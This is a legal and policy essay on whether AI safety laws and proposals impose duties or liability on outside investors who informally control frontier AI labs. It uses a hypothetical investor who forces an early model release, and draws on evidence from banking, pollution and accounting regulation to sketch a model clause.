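Dana would appear on the bill's list of owners, which uses the same 5% and 50% thresholds as New York's. The lab's penalty is higher, at $10,000 a day. As under the state laws, being listed would not give her a duty to protect anyone.

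The bill's emergency orders are different. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a lab's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of the risk and lapses within 45 days. The lab normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
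- A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

An order would bind the lab, its affiliates, and "any other person" who knows about the order and acts in concert with them in the activity it restricts. Anyone bound who breaks the order could owe up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A computing supplier that knowingly kept running a suspended model could be fined even if it owned no part of the lab.

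The criminal penalty fits Dana's case even more closely. A person who "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Suppose the secretary had ordered Dana's lab to hold the model until it finished the biological tests, and Dana knew of the order but told management to release the model anyway. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone was hurt, that she controlled the lab or owned any of it, or that its directors habitually obeyed her.

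But nobody had issued an order when Dana gave her instruction, so she would not have committed this crime. The secretary might also have struggled to justify an order, because unfinished tests leave the lab unsure how dangerous its model is but are not evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The largest labs would have to retain a licensed outside assessor, who must refer an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. An assessor who learned that the lab was about to skip its tests could warn the government in time, but only if the assessor already had some reason to think the model was dangerous.

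The bill would also limit one kind of informal control by the federal government. These orders would be the only way a federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could challenge in court any other restriction imposed for that reason. This would make it harder for an official to delay a release through private pressure. This part of the bill would not apply to an official who pressed a lab to release a model sooner, because that is not a restriction.

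If Congress passed the bill, much of the state legislation could lose its effect. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill is meant to displace laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 on transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so negligence claims against someone like Dana should be largely unaffected.

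### A ban that covers everyone

ABC News reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were introducing a much stricter bill (*Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Under the bill, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligent AI, according to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

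The penalties cover any person or entity that tries to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. Dana would not need to be a developer, an owner or an officer to be covered.

The summary does not explain whether ordering someone else to break the ban counts as trying to violate it. This may not matter much, because under a general federal statute, anyone who commands, induces or procures a federal crime can be punished as if they had committed it. That statute would apply to the ban even if the bill doesn't mention controllers. It does not apply to violations of the state laws, which treat an unsafe release as a civil matter at most.

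Dana would be guilty only if the model was one that the bill prohibits. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors could argue that leading models already meet this definition. But the bill prohibits these systems whether or not a lab has tested them, so Dana's offense would be helping to release a prohibited model, not skipping the tests.

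### Two liability bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures. Unlike the state laws, both bills expressly cover people who control a developer.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. This liability would apply to the worst disasters, such as those that kill at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The act defines a developer as a person that both directed a large training run and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The term also covers anyone who controls that developer by exercising "day-to-day managerial authority" over how it builds, trains, tests or releases models. It excludes passive investors, lenders and individual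 board members who have no such authority.

Authority over releases is enough, so the fact that management ran the rest of the business would not help Dana. She would argue that a few calls over two years were not day-to-day management, and that she had influence but no authority. Victims could answer that a lab launches major models only occasionally, and that she had a say in each one. Her argument is probably better, because "day-to-day" suggests regular involvement. An investor who met the release team every week would find that argument much harder to make.

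The bill separately exempts suppliers of computing power, unless they "direct or materially shape" a model's design, training, evaluation or release. Dana's firm could lose this exemption because of her instruction, but it would not become liable as a result, since the bill makes only frontier developers liable. A supplier that shaped one release, but did not manage releases day to day, would lose the exemption without counting as a frontier developer, and so would not be liable.

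The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* changes one word in the definition of a developer, so that a person qualifies by directing a large training run *or* by developing, maintaining or controlling a frontier model. Victims could therefore argue that Dana controlled the model because she decided when to release it, and they would have less need to prove that she managed the lab day to day. She would try to use the exclusion for investors. The bill also counts individuals and government bodies as persons, so an agency that ran a lab's releases might qualify too.

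A developer would count as the model's manufacturer, and victims would have to prove that the model was defective. Courts would consider whether the developer had tested the model properly before release, so the unfinished biological tests would be important evidence. If Dana counted as a developer and her instruction was a legal cause of the harm, the victims could recover all their damages from her. Developers would also have to keep their test records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

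### Ball's controlling influence

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, drafted a federal statute with a broad definition of control. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), an entity controls another if it has 25% of the votes, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or is "otherwise exercising a controlling influence". American banking law uses nearly the same three tests.

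Regulators supervise those who control a bank, but in Ball's draft, control of an AI developer only helps to determine whether the developer is big enough to be covered. The safety rules apply only if the developer and its affiliates have together spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. If Dana's firm had a controlling influence over the lab, the firm's AI spending would count towards that total, but only the lab would have to publish a safety framework.

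Ball's definition of a *developer*, which can include an individual, comes closer to covering Dana. A developer is a person or entity that determines a model's training objectives and "performs or directs" its training or release, including the decision about when to make it available. Dana directed the release, but she did not choose the training objectives, and the draft requires both. Replacing "and" with "or" would make her a developer, with duties to publish the framework and to name the executive accountable for it. The change would also cover many people who only fine-tune or distribute models, which may be why Ball used "and".

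The draft also requires courts deciding ordinary injury claims to consider who had *material control* of an AI system. Material control requires both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct how the system operates. Dana had no legal authority over the model, so this provision would probably help her.

### The European provider

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on a *provider*. A provider is an individual, organisation or public authority that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. An individual who published a model under her own name could therefore be a provider. Dana's lab released its model under the lab's name, so on a plain reading she is not one.

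Providers of the most powerful models can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must assign responsibility within the firm for severe risks. A board committee might oversee these risks, and executives such as the head of research might manage those that their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how those executives manage risk, and must not also run the core business. An internal auditor or outside assessor checks whether the risk management works. Signatories must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

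This makes it harder for executives to claim that safety was somebody else's job, but the lab assigns every named post. The code covers outsiders in one provision, which requires signatories to describe whether, and by what process, input from external actors, including governments, influences their decisions to go ahead with a model. Because the provision covers influence and not just ownership, an honest answer from Dana's lab would mention her, though the lab might reply that private phone calls are not a process. Even an honest answer would create no duty for her, and a lab can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

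The European Commission might still try to apply its reasoning about X. In that case, it treated Elon Musk as part of the "provider" of a social network because he controlled the companies behind it. The practical argument for reaching whoever makes the decisions is the same for AI models as for social networks. The AI Act expressly allows a provider to be an individual, and its wording covers someone who has a model developed, so a provider need not do the technical work itself. The Commission also enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

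However, the Commission could interpret "provider" in the X case because the Digital Services Act does not define it. The AI Act defines a provider by what someone does with a model and whose name is on it. The definition includes individuals, but this shows only that a person can be a provider by doing those things, not that a company's owner becomes one by controlling the company. The AI Act also uses the competition-law term "undertaking" when it sets most of its other fines, so its drafters knew how to refer to a wider economic unit.

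The second argument is stronger, at least until the EU's courts rule on X. If the courts reject the Commission's approach in that case, the same approach would be very difficult to defend under a statute with a definition. Even if they accept it, the Commission would still have to explain why it could look past the definition. A parent company such as Google is easier to reach because it sells models under its own name and can be a provider in the ordinary sense. In Dana's case, the Commission would probably also fail to prove decisive influence, as it would under the Digital Services Act.

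### Dana under each law

The table assumes that Dana's lab is private and large enough for every law to apply, that each law or proposal was in effect when she gave her instruction, and that no regulator had issued an order about the model.

| Law or proposal | Is Dana named? | Is she bound by a safety duty? | Is she liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, section 1428 | Yes, as an owner of 5% or more | No | No |
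| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, as an owner of 5% or more | Probably not | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, as an owner of 5% or more | No, without an emergency order | No, without an emergency order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | No | Yes, like everyone else | Possibly, if the bill prohibits the model |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | No | No separate duty | Probably not, unless she managed releases day to day |
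| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | No | Possibly, to keep test records | Possibly, if she controlled a defective model |
| Ball's draft | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No, except perhaps in a signatory's account of outside influence | Probably not | Probably not |

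## Does personal liability for controllers change what firms do?

No frontier AI law now in force clearly puts a safety duty on someone like Dana. A legislature that wanted to add one would need some reason to think it would change how outsiders in her position behave. The evidence comes from chemical plants, banks, accounting and workplace safety, and nearly all of it concerns companies or people with formal posts.

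### Pollution after *Bestfoods*

The most persuasive study uses the 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling as a natural experiment. Before the ruling, courts in some American regions could make a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution because it controlled the subsidiary, or merely because it could have. Courts elsewhere already shielded parents more strongly. *Bestfoods* limited operator liability to parents that ran the polluting plant themselves. This gave parents much better protection in the regions that had relied on control and changed little in the rest.

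Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, split about equally between the two sets of regions. Plants had to tell the federal environmental regulator how many pounds of each toxic chemical they released. The paper compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemical, so a parent's money troubles or a new rule on one chemical would not explain the result.

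In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by about 5–9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. The increase was about 17% at plants whose parent was a listed company. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, so a local boom or lax local officials probably did not cause the rise.

The plants polluted more because they cut back by 15–17% on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment barely changed, so higher production does not explain the increase. Akey and Appel found the effect mainly at subsidiaries with weak credit, whose parents had been most likely to have to pay. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price.

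The plants reported their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution, so the percentages are approximate. But the estimate was similar (7.5–9.6%) among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling. The increase was also about the same whether the courts had previously required actual control or only the ability to control, which is weak evidence that the broader test had not deterred parent companies more than the narrower one.

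Every parent in the study was a company that held at least half of a subsidiary's votes, so the results are more relevant to Alphabet's position at Google DeepMind than to Dana's 20%.

### Bankers who could lose their own money

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied the personal liability of bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. A banker who married later therefore had less to lose if his bank failed. Banks run by these men borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The difference was largest when the wife came from a wealthy family.

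This is some of the best evidence that individuals respond to personal liability, though the bankers held formal posts and, unlike most modern executives, risked a large part of their family's wealth.

### What British banks say

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answer for particular parts of a financial firm. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed 140 firms, of which 120 replied. Among those that answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry.

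The PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules worked, and it acknowledged that this called for caution. The survey was voluntary, and Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that it covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions. It also had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. The answers show that executives know about their responsibilities and mostly accept them, but they do not show that banks take fewer dangerous risks.

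A separate survey of bank employees, who have less reason to please the regulator, found a smaller improvement. In 2016, 58% agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and by 2019 this had risen to 66%, but the set of people surveyed changed over those years.

Records of what firms did are less encouraging. In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of only 16 cases in which they disciplined a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules, although there were roughly 7,850 senior roles. The evaluation also could not show that the regime led firms to cut executives' pay more often or by more after something went wrong.

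### Few cases, and mostly small fines

Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, was the first senior manager punished under the regime's conduct rules for senior managers. A botched move to a new computer system in 2018 had left customers unable to use their accounts. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* reports that Abarca was fined £81,620, while the bank had to pay £48.5 million, almost 600 times as much.

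When the PRA fined Mr Hunter, another bank's former chief executive, he became only the third senior manager since 2016 whom either regulator had successfully pursued for breaking the conduct rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*.

The FCA had closed 28 cases against senior managers without action since 2022 and had acted in two, according to figures the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained from the regulator. It opened only one new case in the first ten months of 2024, compared with 11 in 2023 and 12 in 2022. The FCA's chair admitted that it had been taking on nearly every case that came in, so some of the 28 were probably weak from the start.

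The FCA's *Enforcement data* shows that the regulator fined 18 individuals a total of about £7 million in 2025/26, and seven firms about £122 million. These figures do not separate senior managers from other individuals. The FCA did not use its power to restrict a senior manager's approval without that person's agreement in that year or the year before.

A small number of enforcement cases could mean that the regime deters most misconduct, or that regulators miss breaches or cannot prove them. Enforcement figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

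### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government began consulting on a lighter regime in July 2025. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response to that consultation, set out plans to help halve the regime's burden on firms. For some senior posts, a firm would check a candidate itself and notify the regulators, instead of waiting for their approval. A few respondents worried that firms would then appoint unsuitable people under pressure from, for example, their group's headquarters.

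In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 less senior staff. The FCA expects this to save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The bill that would make the necessary legal changes was at committee stage in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

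HM Treasury says a decade of experience has shown that several of the regime's statutory requirements do not improve governance or conduct. Much of its evidence came from the firms that pay for compliance. The reforms mainly reduce vetting and paperwork. Senior managers whom the regulators no longer approve in advance would still have the same personal duties, so the reforms are not evidence that personal liability failed.

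### Signing the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. The act also changed the rules for auditors, boards and internal controls, so it is hard to isolate the effect of personal certification.

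A few weeks before the act passed, the securities regulator ordered executives at several hundred of the largest companies to certify their recent accounts, which allowed a cleaner test. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors hardly reacted to whether executives had signed. Hirtle (2006) studied only 42 banking companies and found that their share prices rose when executives certified. Both studies measured what investors believed, not whether executives reported more honestly.

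Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined company accounts and found that, after the act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An auditor can challenge an estimate much more easily than a decision to cut research. The change coincided with the act as a whole, so certification may not have caused it. Still, it suggests that people under legal pressure may switch to methods that are harder to detect.

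### Officers' safety duties

Australia's personal safety duty on company officers would suit a comparison like Akey and Appel's, because Western Australia adopted it about a decade after most other states and Victoria never did. But the states that adopted it rewrote much of their other safety law at the same time, so a fall in injuries could have several causes.

The evidence on enforcement against employers is better. Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of workplace safety regulation and found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. If individuals respond the same way, an unenforced duty will achieve little.

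### Who really pays

Even a successful claim may cost the defendant nothing. Companies commonly promise to *indemnify* their directors and officers, which means covering their legal costs and some of the sums they have to pay. They also buy insurance for claims that the company can't or won't cover. When Boeing's directors settled, for example, their insurers paid. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American listed companies had paid anything themselves.

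Insurers could encourage caution by charging reckless boards more. But Baker and Griffith, who interviewed people in the industry for a 2010 book, found that insurers did little to monitor how the companies they covered were run.

Legislatures and regulators can restrict this protection. A British company may not indemnify a director against a criminal fine or a regulatory penalty. The FCA also forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff or to insure against those fines, though insurance can still cover the cost of a defence.

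An outsider can get similar protection through an ordinary contract. Dana's computing firm could require the lab to reimburse it for any claim arising from the lab's models. If victims won $100 million from her firm, the lab would repay it, and Dana would lose only about $20 million through her one-fifth stake in the lab. A court might refuse to enforce the promise if she had done wrong deliberately, but probably not if she had been careless.

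Rare enforcement weakens deterrence further. If an early launch would earn Dana's firm $50 million and only one such breach in 20 led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion for the launch to lose money on average. Few regulators could impose that on an individual, although the risk of prison or an industry ban might deter her when a fine would not.

Liability can also miss the person with the most power. A technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent built most of TSB's new computer system, but the PRA fined Abarca, who was responsible at TSB for supervising that company. He may well have deserved the fine, but a parent has less reason to be careful if it can leave a subsidiary's executive to take the blame. The law firm Ashurst suspects that the FCA's newer senior-manager cases mostly concern people at smaller firms.

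HealthSouth, an American hospital company, overstated its profits, and all five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, was the first to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule. He said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009 a civil judge, applying a lower standard of proof, ordered him to pay $2.9 billion. If a chief executive can plausibly blame his finance department, an outsider who never signed anything will find it even easier to blame others.

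### Too much caution, or too few records

Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some partly attributed this to uncertainty about how much they had to document. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) found that listed US companies reduced investment and increased their cash holdings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, relative to British and Canadian companies.

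The law would be meant to make AI labs somewhat more cautious. An investor who insisted on another month of biological testing because she feared being sued would be doing what the legislature wanted. Liability would do harm if it made her refuse to fund useful safety research, or avoid asking about test results so that she could later claim ignorance. Fears that nobody will accept a post that carries personal liability may be exaggerated, since 83% of firms in the survey said the British regime had not made any senior role hard to fill.

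Liability may lead executives to keep more records and outsiders to keep fewer. A bank executive can defend herself by showing that she took reasonable steps, so she has a reason to document them. UK Finance's *SMCR*, an account of an industry survey, reports complaints that the regime made firms concentrate on recording decisions instead of looking at their culture. An outsider's best defence is that she decided nothing, which written evidence could contradict. James Packer's emails, for example, helped investigators establish his influence over Crown Resorts. An investor who knew that such emails could make her personally liable would probably phone instead of writing.

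### People who hold no office

The closest evidence about outsiders concerns lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines a 2008 American ruling that made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up obligations through bankruptcy, which left less money for their other creditors. Bond prices fell, loans became more expensive, and pollution fell among financially weak companies that released the chemicals covered by the ruling.

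The study's explanation is that creditors who stood to lose money had a reason to press companies to pollute less. These creditors held no office, so the result suggests that outsiders can make a company safer when they stand to lose from its accidents. But the creditors risked only the money they had lent, and nobody had to prove that they controlled the company. Higher borrowing costs could also have changed the companies' behaviour without any pressure from lenders.

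None of these studies measured what people who informally control a company do once they become personally liable for its decisions. Researchers would first need to identify those people, and company records rarely show who they are. A test may soon be possible in Britain, because the PRA now treats some controllers as senior managers, while the FCA does not do this for the firms it alone regulates. A researcher could compare the two groups of firms over the next few years, although the firms differ in size and business, and the number of controllers affected is probably small.

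## What would a law that reached the real decision-maker look like?

A legislature that wanted to bind outsiders such as Dana would have to specify which decisions the law covers, what makes someone responsible for them, what that person must do, and how to enforce it. It could borrow most of these provisions from older laws. The proposals written for AI labs are less useful because nearly all of them assign responsibility to someone inside the lab.

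### Proposals to name someone

No published proposal appears to apply Britain's Senior Managers Regime to AI labs as a whole. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It calls for each consequential decision about a frontier model to have a named owner. Before acting, the lab would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still undo it. The lab would add the outcome later. A supervisor inside the lab, paid from a fund shared by several labs, would read the full record and could stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set capability level.

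Rosenbacke and colleagues ask labs to first publish who holds these powers and later sign contracts with a supervisor. They expect that a statute will eventually be needed, because a lab facing a costly stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea.

Other proposals would require less. Anthropic has suggested that each large developer name one "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its safety framework and confirm before each release that it has implemented the framework. An early version of SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring a developer's chief technology officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

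British members of Parliament have asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But that guidance would cover banks and insurers that use AI, not the labs that build it.

Any of these would make it harder for a lab's executives to claim that nobody had decided, but none would give Dana a duty. She might at least appear in the "governance map" that Rosenbacke and colleagues want each lab to publish, because the map would show who can override each decision-maker.

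### The decisions

The FRONTIER Act bill already lists most of the decisions that a law on controllers could cover. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model's weights, and responds to serious incidents. If a law on controllers covered the same decisions, a lab and its investors would be working from one document.

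A law on controllers should add the decision to start a training run, which the bill's list leaves out. It would also need to keep the list's item on how the lab reviews and updates the framework itself, because if Dana could not tell a lab to skip a required test, she might tell it to delete the requirement first. The bill would make the lab publish a justification within 30 days of a major change to the framework, but the lab would not have to disclose who wanted the change.

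A list can also be too long. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including staff decisions about which incidents to class as minor. An investor can't reasonably file a form about each one. A more practical law would cover the listed decisions and any choice to skip, shorten or overrule a step in the framework.

The law should also cover standing instructions to AI agents. If Dana persuaded a lab to have its agents publish a model whenever a rival did, she would not need to call management on the day of the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date, which would at least lead an investigator to the person who set up the agent.

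### The trigger

The hardest choice is which test to use for who counts as a controller. Each existing test, when a legislature applies it to safety decisions, covers some people who don't control those decisions and misses some who do.

| Trigger | Whom it wrongly catches | Whom it wrongly misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors are accustomed to follow the person's instructions (British company law) | An investor whose cautious advice the board regularly takes | Someone who gives one disastrous order, or who goes around the board to management |
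| One third of votes plus managerial authority (Delaware) | A large shareholder who runs sales and leaves safety alone | Dana, and anyone whose power comes from a contract, loyal staff or the state |
| Decisive influence (EU competition law) | A sole owner who never hears about the decision | Someone who controls releases but nothing else |
| Manages the relevant operations (*Bestfoods* and *Okpabi*) | An engineer or consultant who works closely on testing but decides nothing | An owner who starves the safety team of money or sets impossible deadlines |

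Delaware's test would probably catch the fewest people wrongly, but it would also miss most of the outsiders whose influence over AI labs worries people. Decisive influence is better suited to making a parent company share its lab's fines. The parent can be liable for a fine without having done anything wrong, and the rise in pollution after *Bestfoods* suggests that parents take more care when they may have to pay. Decisive influence would be a harsh trigger for a personal duty, because an owner could breach the duty without knowing there was a decision to make.

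For personal duties, the operations test is the best starting point because it focuses on the dangerous decision itself. It should be changed so that a single instruction is enough, as it is under Article 192 of China's Company Law. It should also cover some commercial demands, or Dana could get her early release by presenting it as a supplier's deadline. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill uses a version of this test, but Dana would probably escape liability because the bill requires day-to-day authority.

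But people cannot be sure in advance whether they meet any such test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants AI laws to apply above fixed amounts of computing and spending, so that a company can tell whether a law covers it without anyone's "discretionary judgement". The same reasoning would favour defining a controller as anyone who holds at least a fixed percentage of shares. Investors would like that, but those who wanted to avoid the duty could hold slightly fewer shares or get their power through a contract instead.

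A legislature could use fixed thresholds to decide who goes on a register and a functional test to decide who is liable. Mistakenly holding a harmless investor liable could do her far more harm than mistakenly listing her, which would mean some paperwork.

### The duties

The lab would file the register. It would list everyone with 5% of the shares or votes, as New York's law will do for the owners of private labs. It would also list anyone who can appoint a director, block a safety decision, or cut off at least a tenth of the lab's computing power. The computing threshold would probably put SpaceX on Anthropic's register. Everyone listed would have to check their own entry, much as the named head of a South Korean business group must supply accurate information.

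A regulator could realistically read the contracts behind these entries, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten companies in the United States that build frontier systems. It should not publish all of the contracts because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede about their own map, a document that shows who can override a decision also shows a lobbyist or a foreign spy whom to pressure. The regulator could publish the names and keep the terms confidential.

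Being on the register would not create a duty to supervise the lab. An investor who stayed out of safety decisions would have no further duties, which partly answers the objection that labs would lose funding. In Britain, the trade association techUK raised a similar objection to criminal liability for senior managers in the Online Safety Bill, arguing that investors would see the country as riskier and that managers could face prosecution "even when using their best endeavours". A duty that applies only to people who give instructions, and requires only reasonable care, is easier to defend. Some investors would still charge more for their money or invest elsewhere.

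Anyone who directed a safety decision would have to exercise due diligence first. Australia's six duties for company officers are too much to ask of an outsider, who has no right to inspect the lab's records. But the law could reasonably require her to ask which tests were unfinished, read the answer, and listen to whoever was responsible for the tests. It would also forbid her to press the lab to break its safety framework.

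Lastly, she would have to record her instruction. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about labs' testing and governance makes it hard to establish who is liable after harm, and they propose documentation rules drawn from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. A record of outside instructions would fit easily into these rules.

Dana could try to avoid the law by phoning an executive. The law could require the executive to record the call too, and protect him if he did so promptly. Each would then have to trust the other not to report it. If only one of them filed a record, the regulator would know which call to investigate. This would not work if the two trusted each other completely, or if the executive knew what Dana wanted without being told.

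### Enforcement

A specialist regulator should act first, because it can demand messages and inspect the lab before anyone is hurt. Victims should also be able to sue, but they would begin with very little evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability because the records that would prove negligence are inside the labs. The law could also address this lack of evidence by letting victims rely on the regulator's findings in their lawsuits.

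Slabe puts the burden of proof on a lab because the lab has the evidence. That reason is weaker for an outsider, who may never have seen the test records, though she does know what she asked and read before giving an instruction. For a civil penalty, the regulator could prove that she gave the instruction and that the lab followed it, and she would then have to show that she had made reasonable enquiries. Even this would be controversial. Britain legislated to make senior bankers prove they had taken reasonable steps, then dropped the rule before it took effect. For any offence that carries a prison sentence, prosecutors should have to prove the whole case.

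Fines would have to be large. The Future of Life Institute bill caps most civil penalties at $5 million per violation, a tenth of what Dana's computing firm might earn from an early launch. A penalty of several times the gain would be more useful. A regulator could also suspend Dana's votes or ban her from directing safety decisions at any lab. It could forbid a supplier from cutting off a lab within, say, 90 days of the lab refusing an instruction that would have broken its framework. Dana's managers knew she could cut off their computers, and a rule like this would have given them time to find others.

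Legislators seem more willing to accept criminal liability for breaking a precise rule than for causing harm. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in April 2026 British lawmakers backed a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images shared without consent, and criminal liability for technology executives whose companies fail to remove them. They rejected proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful AI chatbots. One debate is weak evidence, but it suggests that an offence of knowingly ordering a lab to skip a required test would be more likely to pass than an offence of contributing to a disaster.

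The law would also have to deal with indemnities. The Future of Life Institute bill cancels contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability. But the contract that would protect Dana is one in which the lab promises to reimburse her firm. A law aimed at controllers should cancel those promises too. It could still allow insurance against victims' claims, since banning that might leave victims with less money to recover.

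Foreign controllers are harder to punish, but the law can usually act on the lab instead. It could forbid a lab to follow safety instructions from anyone who had not registered and accepted the regulator's jurisdiction. It could also target a foreign investor's shares, dividends and contracts with the lab. If the lab were abroad, the regulator could do little beyond restricting its access to the market, and that would not stop a lab that had already published its weights.

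### A model clause

The following clause is the author's illustration, and no legislature has considered it:

> If a frontier developer follows a person's instruction on a safety decision, that person must take reasonable care to avoid serious harm to the public, must not cause the developer to breach its published safety framework, and must file a record of the instruction within two working days. These duties apply whether or not the person holds office at the developer or owns shares in it. An instruction includes a commercial demand that the person knows the developer cannot meet without breaching the framework. Asking for more testing, stronger security or a later release can breach only the duty to file a record. Any promise by the developer to reimburse the person for a breach is void.

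Other clauses would define a "person" to include companies and public bodies, exempt junior staff and professional advisers, and set out the register and penalties.

To spare ordinary lenders, the sentence about commercial demands depends on what the person making the demand knows. Revenue targets that Google set for Anthropic would count only if Google knew that Anthropic couldn't meet them without breaking its framework. That gives investors a reason not to ask whether their demands are compatible with the framework. To limit this, the law could let a lab's head of safety warn an investor in writing that a demand was incompatible, after which the investor could not claim ignorance.

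Another objection is that an investor could become liable for pressing for safety. Without the sentence about more testing, an investor who insisted on an extra month of biological tests might face a claim if thieves stole the model during that month. Even with that sentence, her emails asking for the tests might still help prove that she was a shadow director, so the statute should also say that requests for more safety do not count as evidence of control under company law.

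### Dana and five others

Dana would breach all three duties if the lab's framework required the biological tests. She told management to release the model, management did so, and she filed no record. She could argue that management had already decided to launch and so had not followed her instruction. Victims claiming damages would have to prove that the tests would have found the danger, but the regulator would not. If the framework did not require the tests, she could still have failed to take reasonable care.

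**An owner who runs the parent company** would be in the same position as Dana if he ordered a release before testing was complete. It would not matter that he held no post at the lab or that he spoke for the parent. But if he only demanded faster growth, and the lab's chief executive guessed that he would not tolerate a delay, the clause would not cover him. Making the parent share the lab's fines would partly fill that gap.

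A cloud supplier with a veto over releases would go on the register, but having the veto would not itself be a breach. If it used the veto to hold a model back, it would only have to file a record, even if it was really protecting a competing product, which is a matter for competition law. If it agreed to a release only if the lab switched off a monitoring system that slowed the supplier's chips, it would owe all three duties.

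**A trustee who elects directors** does not instruct the lab by voting, but she would if she told a director to approve a release or lose his seat. This leaves a serious gap in the clause, because she could silently replace a cautious director with a reckless one. Requiring anyone who removes a director during a safety dispute to give the regulator reasons would help. The clause also wouldn't make her intervene when she learned of a danger, though intervening is arguably the purpose of a trust like Anthropic's.

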